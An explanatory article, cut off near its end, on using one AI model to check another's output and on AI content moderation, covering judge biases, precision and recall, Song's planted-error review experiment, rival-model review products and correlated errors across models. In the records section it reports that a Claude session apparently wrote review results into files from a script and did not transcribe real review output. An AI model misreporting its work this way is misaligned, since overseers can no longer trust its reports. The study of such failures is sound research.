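# Using One AI Model to Check Another: Multi-Model Review and AI Content Moderation

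## What it means for one model to check another

In multi-model review, one AI model examines another model's work before anyone relies on it. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write answers, reports and computer code. The generator produces the work, and the checker accepts, rejects, scores or criticises it. In AI content moderation, the checker reads what people post on a social network and decides whether it breaks the network's rules.

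### Why the output needs checking, and why people cannot read it all

LLMs produce false statements as fluently as true ones, a fault known as hallucination. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues collected 170 answers from eleven models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and split the answers into 1,913 separate claims. Annotators then searched a fixed list of vetted websites for evidence. Of the claims that this evidence could settle, 21% were false. For example, one answer included the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when it is actually free.

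Those questions came from rumours, so the rate is probably worse than in everyday use. The newest models do much better on narrower topics. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models in conversations about stroke care. Four of the models in its June 2026 round, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, made none of the kinds of error it counted. OpenAI's older o3 had produced nine hallucinations in the October 2025 round.

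Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for annotation, and the average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking an answer that a model writes in seconds cost roughly $85.

The squeeze on reviewers is easiest to see in software, where programmers submit each change as a "pull request" for colleagues to read before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company while the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39%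 to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects. The company is an extreme case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools.

The shift looks milder elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% of respondents worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote.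 A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

### Four forms of check

A judge model scores an answer or picks the better of two. Ranking a whole list is also common, as *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes. Suppose a shop runs a chatbot, and a second model grades every reply from 1 to 5 for whether it dealt with the customer's question. The manager then reads only the replies that scored 1 or 2. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists several judge biases unrelated to merit, including position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, and verbosity bias, a preference for long answers.

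A critic writes out the faults it finds. Microsoft added one to Researcher, the report-writing assistant in its office software, in March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). Microsoft says that by default OpenAI's GPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude then reviews it for structure, completeness and sourcing. A written criticism is more useful than a low score to whoever has to revise the draft, and a reader can check it and may find that the critic was wrong.

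A panel is several checkers that examine the same item and vote. An insurer could give each claim form to three models and pay without further reading when two of them find it in order. (Researcher's Council feature looks similar, but it only sets the work of two models side by side and leaves the choice to the user.)

A filter blocks items based on its own verdict, as the spam filter in an email account does. Many filters are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories, and they output a category without explanation. Any judge becomes a filter once someone sets it to block everything below a minimum score. Its mistakes then take effect immediately, because no person reviews the verdict first.

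### What a checker catches and what it costs

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A checker passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones.

| | Checker passes | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad answers | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Before the check, 20% of the answers were wrong. Of the 78 that pass, 6 are wrong, or 7.7%. The check also discards 8 good answers.

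Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds: 14 of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct: 14 of 22, or 64%. A false positive is a sound answer that the checker marks as faulty, and there are 8 of them. ("Positive" here means that the alarm went off. Some papers count the other way round and call a correct answer the positive.) F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

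F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a checker could not get a high F1 by rejecting all 100 answers. It would have perfect recall but 20% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 60%, but F1 would be 0.33.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. The checker in the table gives the right verdict on 86 answers out of 100, but passing every answer unread would give the right verdict on 80. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the accuracy of passing everything or rejecting everything, whichever is higher, which leaves this checker with 6 points. If only one answer in ten were wrong, a checker would need more than 90% accuracy to score above zero. But this scale counts both kinds of mistake equally. A checker that scores below zero may still be useful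 where passing a wrong answer could injure a patient and rejecting a good one means a minute of rewriting.

Real checkers differ widely on these measures. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had people review an LLM judge's verdicts on answers to legal questions by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The reviewers found 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge had caught about 97% of those, which is its recall. But it had also rejected answers that the reviewers considered correct, some of them because they lacked detail. These made up 10.8% of all answers and brought its precision down to about 72%. A checker of answers about heart-disease guidelines had a precision of only 47%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 alarms, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest came from differences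 between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

Auditing only the items a checker flags cannot measure its recall, because the errors it misses are among the items it passed. A person who reviews only flagged items will miss those errors too. In the survey that Kerner reported, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. In the table, that person reads 22 answers instead of 100 and can restore the 8 good ones, but does not see the 6 bad answers that passed.

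### When checking is easier than producing

A model can catch errors that a similar model has just made, partly because some work is much easier to check than to do. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds examples from everyday use of LLMs, such as running code, clicking a link to see whether the page exists, and giving a proof to the program Lean. Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so checking a proof this way takes no ingenuity, even though finding it may take a great deal.

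A failing test works the same way. If a program should sort a list and returns 3, 1, 2, anyone can see that it is wrong without understanding the code. A passing test proves less, since it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who has already written a thorough set of tests can check any number of attempts quickly.

For other tasks the advantage shrinks or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a reason. A generator needs only one right answer, which is easier to find when a question has many, while a checker must judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that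 differ in structure by giving one an extra link, but much harder to decide whether two large networks that somebody else drew have the same structure.

A factual claim is hard to check without a source. Nothing in the sentence "the agency approved this drug in 2019" shows whether it is true. The checker has to rely on what it retained from its training text, which is also where the generator got the claim. In the tests for *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o judged 53.2% of claims correctly from memory, compared with 76.4% for a system that searched the web. Newer models remember more, but evidence still makes a large difference. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), LLMs gained 14 to 22 points of accuracy when they received evidence chosen by human annotators instead of automatic search results. A search tool alone may not be enough, since one frontier model in those tests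 did worse with the retrieved documents than with the claim alone. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer also tend to make the dangerous kind of mistake, giving credit to wrong answers.

A checker's memory is still useful. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted, much as a person may recognise a name without being able to recall it. After the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but could still confirm both the old and new answers as correct. A checker in that state would approve outdated claims. A model also has to see a fact often enough in training to recognise it. Few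 web pages repeat winning lottery numbers, and even the large commercial models in the study never became reliable at both stating and confirming them, whatever the year of the draw.

### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose a second checker with the same pass rates reviews the 78 accepted answers. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it passes about 2 of the 6 remaining bad answers and about 65 of the 72 good ones, and the error rate drops from 7.7% to 2.7%. If it misses exactly what the first one missed, all 6 bad answers pass again. If it also rejects about 7 of the 72 good answers, the error rate rises to 8.5%, because the same number of errors remain among fewer accepted answers. The checkers in the two cases are equally accurate and differ only in correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce.

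Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares model review to auditing and peer review, which are useful only to the extent that the reviewer is independent of the work. Two common methods give LLM reviewers some independence. Fresh-session review gives the output to the same model in a new conversation, without the exchange that led to it. This removes any pull towards defending earlier reasoning, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Cross-model review gives the output to a different model, which may have different gaps. However, two developers can easily have trained on much the same web pages, so the overlap between their models' errors needs to be measured.

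Adding more checkers does not help when they all lack the same information. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested three small GPT models as judges of code containing realistic errors that other models had made up. When the error was a call to a package (a ready-made piece of software) that does not exist, all three judges accepted it 83.5% of the time. Each judge accepted 93% of these fakes on average, so three judges with that error rate would have failed together about 80% of the time even if their errors were independent. The main problem was that nobody can tell a plausible package name from a real one without looking it up. A fourth judge without access to a list of packages would have had the same problem, whereas a simple search of such a list would have exposed most of the fakes.

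### The same device pointed at human posts

Content moderation means deciding whether users' posts and accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on the decision. A model can check a post against those rules in much the same way that it checks an answer for correctness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes LLM judges as evaluating both human-written and machine-written content. If the 100 items in the table are comments and 20 of them break a rule against threats, the filter removes 14 threats, misses 6 and deletes 8 permitted comments. Recall is now the share of violations that the filter finds, and a false positive is a permitted post that it removes.

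Content moderation also has easy and hard checks. A link to a known scam site is easy to check because the model can look it up. A rumour that a hospital has closed its emergency ward is harder because it is a factual claim and the model has no source at hand. A threat that someone quotes in order to report it is also hard, because it contains the same words as the threat itself.

In content moderation, the other party is a person who can respond to the filter. Someone who wants to get a threat past it can see what stays up and reword accordingly, so last month's recall figure may overstate the filter's recall today. Someone whose harmless comment was removed can complain, so appeals reveal some false positives. The platform has to find missed violations through users' reports or by sampling the posts that stayed up. Violations are also usually a much smaller share of posts than the one in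 five assumed here, which lowers precision even when the filter's pass rates stay the same.

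## An experiment with 150 planted errors

Measuring whether a second model catches what the first one missed requires work with known errors. Song had a model write 30 pieces of work with five planted errors in each, then counted how many errors each reviewer found. The study is small and some of its records are poor, but it compares fresh-session and cross-model review on the same material and measures how much their findings overlap.

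### Earlier results on self-correction

The simplest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that LLMs could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse (cited in Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*). For example, a model may change a correct answer to a sum just because the user asked it to check. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of existing research, found no study in which feedback from a prompted LLM led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as from a software tool.

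A model may miss some of its own errors because of where they appear, rather than because it lacks the knowledge to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on identical errors placed in their own output and in text from outside. The models often corrected an error in the outside text but missed it in their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained for step-by-step reasoning. When the model's output was made to include a word that usually introduces a correction, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently detect many of these errors.

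When a model reviews its work in a new session, it receives the work as outside text. The new session is also much shorter. Song estimates that producing a document often takes more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of conversation, while reviewing the finished document takes about 5,000. Song tested review in a new session first with one model, then added models from other developers as reviewers.

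### Ten ways to review the same work

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model also planted the errors, in separate sessions. Each artifact received five: a factual mistake, an internal contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an omission.

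Of the 150 planted errors, 30 were critical, 60 major and 60 minor. One error is in a program that counts working days. Python numbers Saturday as day 5 and Sunday as day 6, but the program skips only day 6, so it counts Saturdays as working days. Another error is in a presentation script, which wrongly credits OpenAI with creating the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic created the protocol, which is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

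Four of the ten review conditions used Claude. In plain self-review, Claude checked the program in the same conversation where it had written it, with the user's request and its own replies still in view. In repeated self-review, the user then thanked Claude and asked it to check again, especially the parts it had not mentioned. In fresh-session review, a new Claude session received only the program. In the fourth condition, a new session received the program and the original request.

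The other six conditions used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every artifact both with and without the original request, and never saw the conversation. Song ran everything three times, for a total of 900 sessions, and later excluded 44 of them because 14 calls had failed and one run of 30 self-reviews had doubtful records.

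Every reviewer had to list the faults it found, with a location, a type and a severity for each. A simple program then compared each list with the planted errors. It gave a finding three points for naming the exact line, or one point for naming a line within five of it. It added up to four points for sharing words with the description of the error and one point for the right type. Two points were enough for a match, and any finding without a match counted as a false positive.

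### One significant difference

| Reviewer | What it sees | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session | Artifact only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, self-review | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
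| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, new session | Request and artifact | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, repeated self-review | Conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

(Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so the column differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two.)

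Song compared the nine other conditions with fresh-session review and corrected for running nine tests, since at least one is fairly likely to look significant by chance. Only repeated self-review differed significantly (adjusted p = 0.011). GPT-5.4's 3.7-point lead could easily be due to chance, although a test on 30 artifacts could also miss a real difference of that size.

GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when both saw the request. The uncorrected p-value for that gap is 0.020, or 0.071 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing, and the gap would not be significant after correction. Flash had the highest precision of all, but it scored lower than GPT-5.4 because of its recall, finding only one in five planted errors.

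The prompt may also explain the one significant result. The second pass had instructions to concentrate on parts that the first had not mentioned. A reviewer that follows these instructions will leave out errors it has already reported, so the second pass's score alone understates how much it adds to the first. In the first run, the two passes together matched 53 of the 150 errors (35%), compared with an average of 28% for a single self-review.

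Starting a fresh session did not clearly help either. Fresh-session review scored only 1.5 points above a single self-review (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's earlier paper claimed an advantage for fresh sessions, but that claim was based on the first of three runs. Fresh-session review had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The same model with the same instructions varied by 13.5 points between runs, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the table.

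All the scores are low. The average fresh-session review listed 4.5 faults, of which 1.4 matched planted errors, and missed another 3.6 planted errors. It found 40% of the critical errors and 18% of the minor ones. GPT-5.4 found about two in five errors. It did best on factual mistakes (58%) and contradictions (53%) and worst on omissions (21%), where the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

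Cross-model review also brought its own kind of false positive, caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. By Song's keyword count, these made up 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist when it did. Severity labels were a poor guide to which findings to trust, since these reviewers marked 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false ones as major or critical. Claude's labels separated the two somewhat better, at 55% and 28%.

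### Code and documents

Fresh-session review did better than GPT-5.4 on code but worse on the tutorials, a difference that the averages don't show. On code, fresh-session review had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, fresh-session review scored 24.5%, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 40.7% without it.

The result for tutorials is firmer than the result for code. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, and all four Claude conditions scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Claude's lead on code depends on how one weighs missed errors against false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted code errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). On these figures, GPT-5.4 would suit someone who wants to miss as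 few bugs as possible and can tolerate more false alarms.

Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its patterns better, while a different model brings other expectations to a document, but the experiment doesn't test this. Each category also has only ten artifacts, and some scores within a category change a lot for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-5.4's score on presentation scripts rose from 15.4% to 25.8% when it did not see the request, while its score on code fell by 7 points.

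### Counting the overlap

Two reviewers with equal scores may still be worth combining if they find different errors. In the first run, fresh-session review matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, also given only the artifact, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56 + 64 − 35), or 56.7%, and missed the other 65.

If the two had found errors independently of each other, GPT-5.4 would have caught the same share of the errors that Claude found as of all the others:

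expected overlap = 150 × (56/150) × (64/150) ≈ 24

expected total = 56 + 64 − 24 = 96

The actual overlap was 35 and the total was 85. So the two models' misses were correlated, as Kim and colleagues also found among more than 350 models. Some errors are easier to spot than others, and any two reviewers will tend to find the easier ones first.

Two fresh-session Claude reviews together matched 64 errors, 21 fewer than the mixed pair. This difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, adjusted p = 0.006). Across the combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. These combinations reuse the same reviews, so they don't independently confirm the result.

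Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number that either found. Overlap averaged 60% between a fresh Claude session and a self-review, 52% between two fresh Claude sessions, 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opening a new session apparently did little to change which errors Claude noticed. Flash's low recall may partly explain its lower overlap with Claude, since a reviewer that finds few errors cannot share many. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

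### A different reviewer or a better one

The mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 notices different things, or because it is a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors in the first run. The three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29, so the second Claude review in the pair had far fewer matches to add, even before excluding errors that both reviews found.

Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps separate the explanations. The mixed pair should clearly do better if the benefit came from the difference between the models, while two GPT-5.4 reviews should do at least as well if it came only from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. On the 29 artifacts without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The confidence interval for this gain of 4.1 percentage points runs from −2.1 to 10.3, so the data are compatible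 with either a useful benefit from mixing models or no benefit.

These results therefore give a team that runs two Claude reviews good reason to replace one with GPT-5.4. The experiment does not show whether a team that runs GPT-5.4 twice should replace one of those reviews with Claude. To settle that, a researcher would need equally capable reviewers from different developers, and work written by each reviewer.

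### The records and the scoring

Song is the sole author. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, although one reader's public comments on the first version prompted additions to the second. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted much of the text under Song's direction. Claude therefore wrote the artifacts, planted the errors in them, reviewed them and helped calculate the scores.

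The experiment's most serious weakness is its records of the Claude reviews. A Claude session transcribed all 360 reviews into result files, and no raw output survives to check them against. In the self-review run that Song excluded, 92% of the fault descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so they may not be real review output. Song treats the other runs as unverified, including the fresh-session reviews, the baseline for the paper's comparisons. If Song had kept the excluded run, fresh-session review would have appeared significantly better than self-review in the earlier paper's three-way test (p = 0.043).

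Nobody checked the automatic matcher by hand. It gives three points to a finding that names the right line and counts it as correct, even if the finding describes a different problem. It can also count a real error as a false positive, because Claude surely made some unplanted errors when it wrote the artifacts. Every reviewer's true precision is therefore uncertain, and the scoring could penalise a thorough reviewer more than a careless one.

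Language may also have affected the scores. The matcher compares the words in each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have scored them too low. GPT-5.4 may have had the advantage of access to the answer files. It ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files in its working directory, and Song did not record which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but that does not prove it had no access to them.

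### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors make recall measurable, but they may differ from the errors models make on their own. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of LLMs as code reviewers, scores were much lower on real pull requests than on synthetic test cases. It would be unwise to expect a mixed pair to find 57% of the errors in ordinary work.

Song tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of GPT-4 and Llama 2 answers with verdicts from several checkers. The models made these errors themselves. Across 649 wrong answers, a mixed pair of checkers had a recall only 0.5 points higher (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2) than two checks by the model that wrote the answer. This is weak evidence against the main result because the models date from early 2024 or before and the two same-model checks differed only in prompt wording.

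Song also had reviewers check analyses of 12 news articles against 43 errors that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had identified. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors and fresh-session Claude found 56%. But no reviewer had a precision above 15.5%, so a person would have had to read six or seven findings for each correct one.

Song's earlier paper provided an unplanned test, because it went through several fresh-session reviews before publication. One session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables. A later session focused on the references found that 7 of the 15 entries had wrong or invented author names, which the earlier reviews had missed. The published version still attributed two figures to *Self-Correction Bench* that do not appear in it. Song found them later by checking each citation against its source, which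 no reviewer can do from the text alone.

### Studies with other designs

A much larger study more clearly supports using a different model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge answers to nine sets of problems, from sudoku to graduate-level science questions. They measured "verifier gain", the share of correct answers among those a checker accepts minus the share among all answers. For example, if 80% of all answers are correct and a checker accepts 78 answers, of which 72 are correct, its gain is 92.3 − 80 = 12.3 percentage points.

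The gain was largest when the checker belonged to a different model family from the generator, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Each checker saw only the problem and the answer, so withholding the earlier conversation was evidently not enough to make self-checking as effective as checking by another model. Lu and colleagues also compared pairs of different models and found that a checker accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled the checker's own.

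Some of the difference may come from how much room there was for improvement. A strong model that checks itself starts with mostly correct answers, whereas its cross-family score is an average over many generators, including much weaker ones. Newer models also check themselves as they work, so one more self-check has less to add. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, but in only 1–2% of those of the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters, and the problems had short answers, so the results may not carry over to commercial models that review long documents.

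A model's price is a poor guide to how well it reviews. Song's lightweight reviewer did badly, but in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at code review in three conditions. Haiku also scored higher than Sonnet on another benchmark. A team that wants to save money would have to test the cheaper model on the team's own material.

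*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) avoids several of Song's problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each serve as both writer and reviewer, with same-model pairs as controls. The reviewer receives the task and the program, cannot run anything, and must return a finished program instead of comments. The researchers score that program the same way as the original, so they need no matcher for written findings. But the score combines the ability to find bugs with the ability to fix them, because a reviewer may notice a bug and fail to fix it, or break something that worked.

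### Products that pair rival models

Companies began to sell this kind of review before evidence of how well it works was available. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets users of Anthropic's Claude Code call Codex without leaving their session (*codex-plugin-cc*, 2026). One command reviews the latest changes, another questions the design and its assumptions, and a third hands the whole problem to Codex. OpenAI's forum post, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, recommends the plugin for a second pass by a different agent but does not report how many errors it catches.

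GitHub, the code-hosting company, published results for Rubber Duck, a reviewer in its command-line coding assistant. When Claude does the work, GPT-5.4 criticises the plan, code or tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. If Sonnet alone solved 40% of the problems and Opus 50%, the pair would solve about 47.5%. On problems that involved three or more files and many steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

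The examples GitHub gives are real bugs. In one, a loop overwrote its own result on each pass, so a search page would have silently lost three of its four filters. But GitHub only compared Sonnet with and without a reviewer, and gave no result for a second Sonnet or Opus session as the reviewer. The improvement might have come from having any second review, or from GPT-5.4 being the better programmer. On 7 May, GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that Claude also reviews work by GPT models. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes the result as "two independent perspectives", which is a stronger claim than Song's overlap figures support.

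Microsoft's evidence for Critique, the function in Researcher that has Claude review a report by GPT, leaves the same question open. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reported that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That system was Perplexity's research tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The two products also differ in how they search and write, so the comparison cannot show how much the review contributed.

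Developers also have to decide how these products handle the reviewer's findings. In Song's experiment, about seven in ten of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error, and a generator that acted on all of them could damage sound work. GitHub's reviewer can read the code but not change it, and the main model decides which criticisms to accept. This protects good code from a bad reviewer, but it also lets the main model dismiss reports of its own mistakes.

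*Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, describes a stricter procedure. The reviewer starts in a fresh session with the change and the current code, but without the other model's explanation of why the change is right. The model that wrote the code must answer every finding and cite evidence if it disagrees. For example, if the reviewer claims that no test covers two customers with the same user number, the writer can point to a test that does, and the reviewer checks it in the next round. The number of rounds is capped, and any serious objection still unresolved after the last round goes to a person.

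## How often models make the same mistakes, and how that biases judging

In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude missed the same planted errors more often than two independent reviewers would have. Software engineers found the same problem forty years earlier in human-written programs.

### Programs written apart that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All N versions then run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to test such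 programs by comparing their outputs, because nobody would have to work out the correct output if two versions agreed.

All of this depended on versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

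Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Californian program failed on 97 inputs, and one of the Virginian programs failed on 94 of those. The Virginian program failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, so the expected overlap by chance was less than one input.

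Some of the shared faults were geometry errors. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual slips first, so the faults that survive are more often the common ones.

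Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study had concluded only that separate versions may still help, but less than a calculation based on independence predicts. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The method was also expensive, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), LLMs have made programs cheap to write, and people are starting to experiment with many versions again.

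### When two models are both wrong

LLMs have more in common than 27 students do, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published answers from two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032.

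Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Each question on Helm has four options, three of them wrong, so two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models actually agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but pairs agreed 42.3% of the time. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of the pairs on Helm and for every pair on Hugging Face.

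Even unrelated models can share more errors than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. The pairs still shared more errors than this estimate predicted, but the excess was moderate, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

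So tempting options probably explain a good part of the 60%. That matters for understanding why models fail together, but much less for using one model to check another, because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the writer will approve it, whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By the study's coefficients, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with about 5 points on Hugging Face. A team that replaces a weak reviewer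 from its own supplier with a strong one from a rival may therefore end up with errors that are more correlated than before, though probably fewer overall.

Nobody has established why accurate models from different companies share errors. Their common training text is an obvious possible cause. Knight and Leveson's point about testing may also apply, since improving a model could remove the unusual mistakes that another model would have caught and leave the ones that nearly all models make. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so better models may be more likely to choose them.

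A company's name is a poor guide to how different its model is, but samples of the model's writing may be more useful. Tieman and Markou took the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, much as a zip program would. Two texts that share patterns compress better together. Pairs of models whose writing shared the fewest patterns had an excess of 0.09 in shared errors, compared with 0.17 for the pairs that shared the most. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs at all. The relationship between shared patterns and shared errors is fairly weak, so the compression test would help in choosing among many candidates but would not guarantee that any one pair is independent.

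### A measure that allows for accuracy

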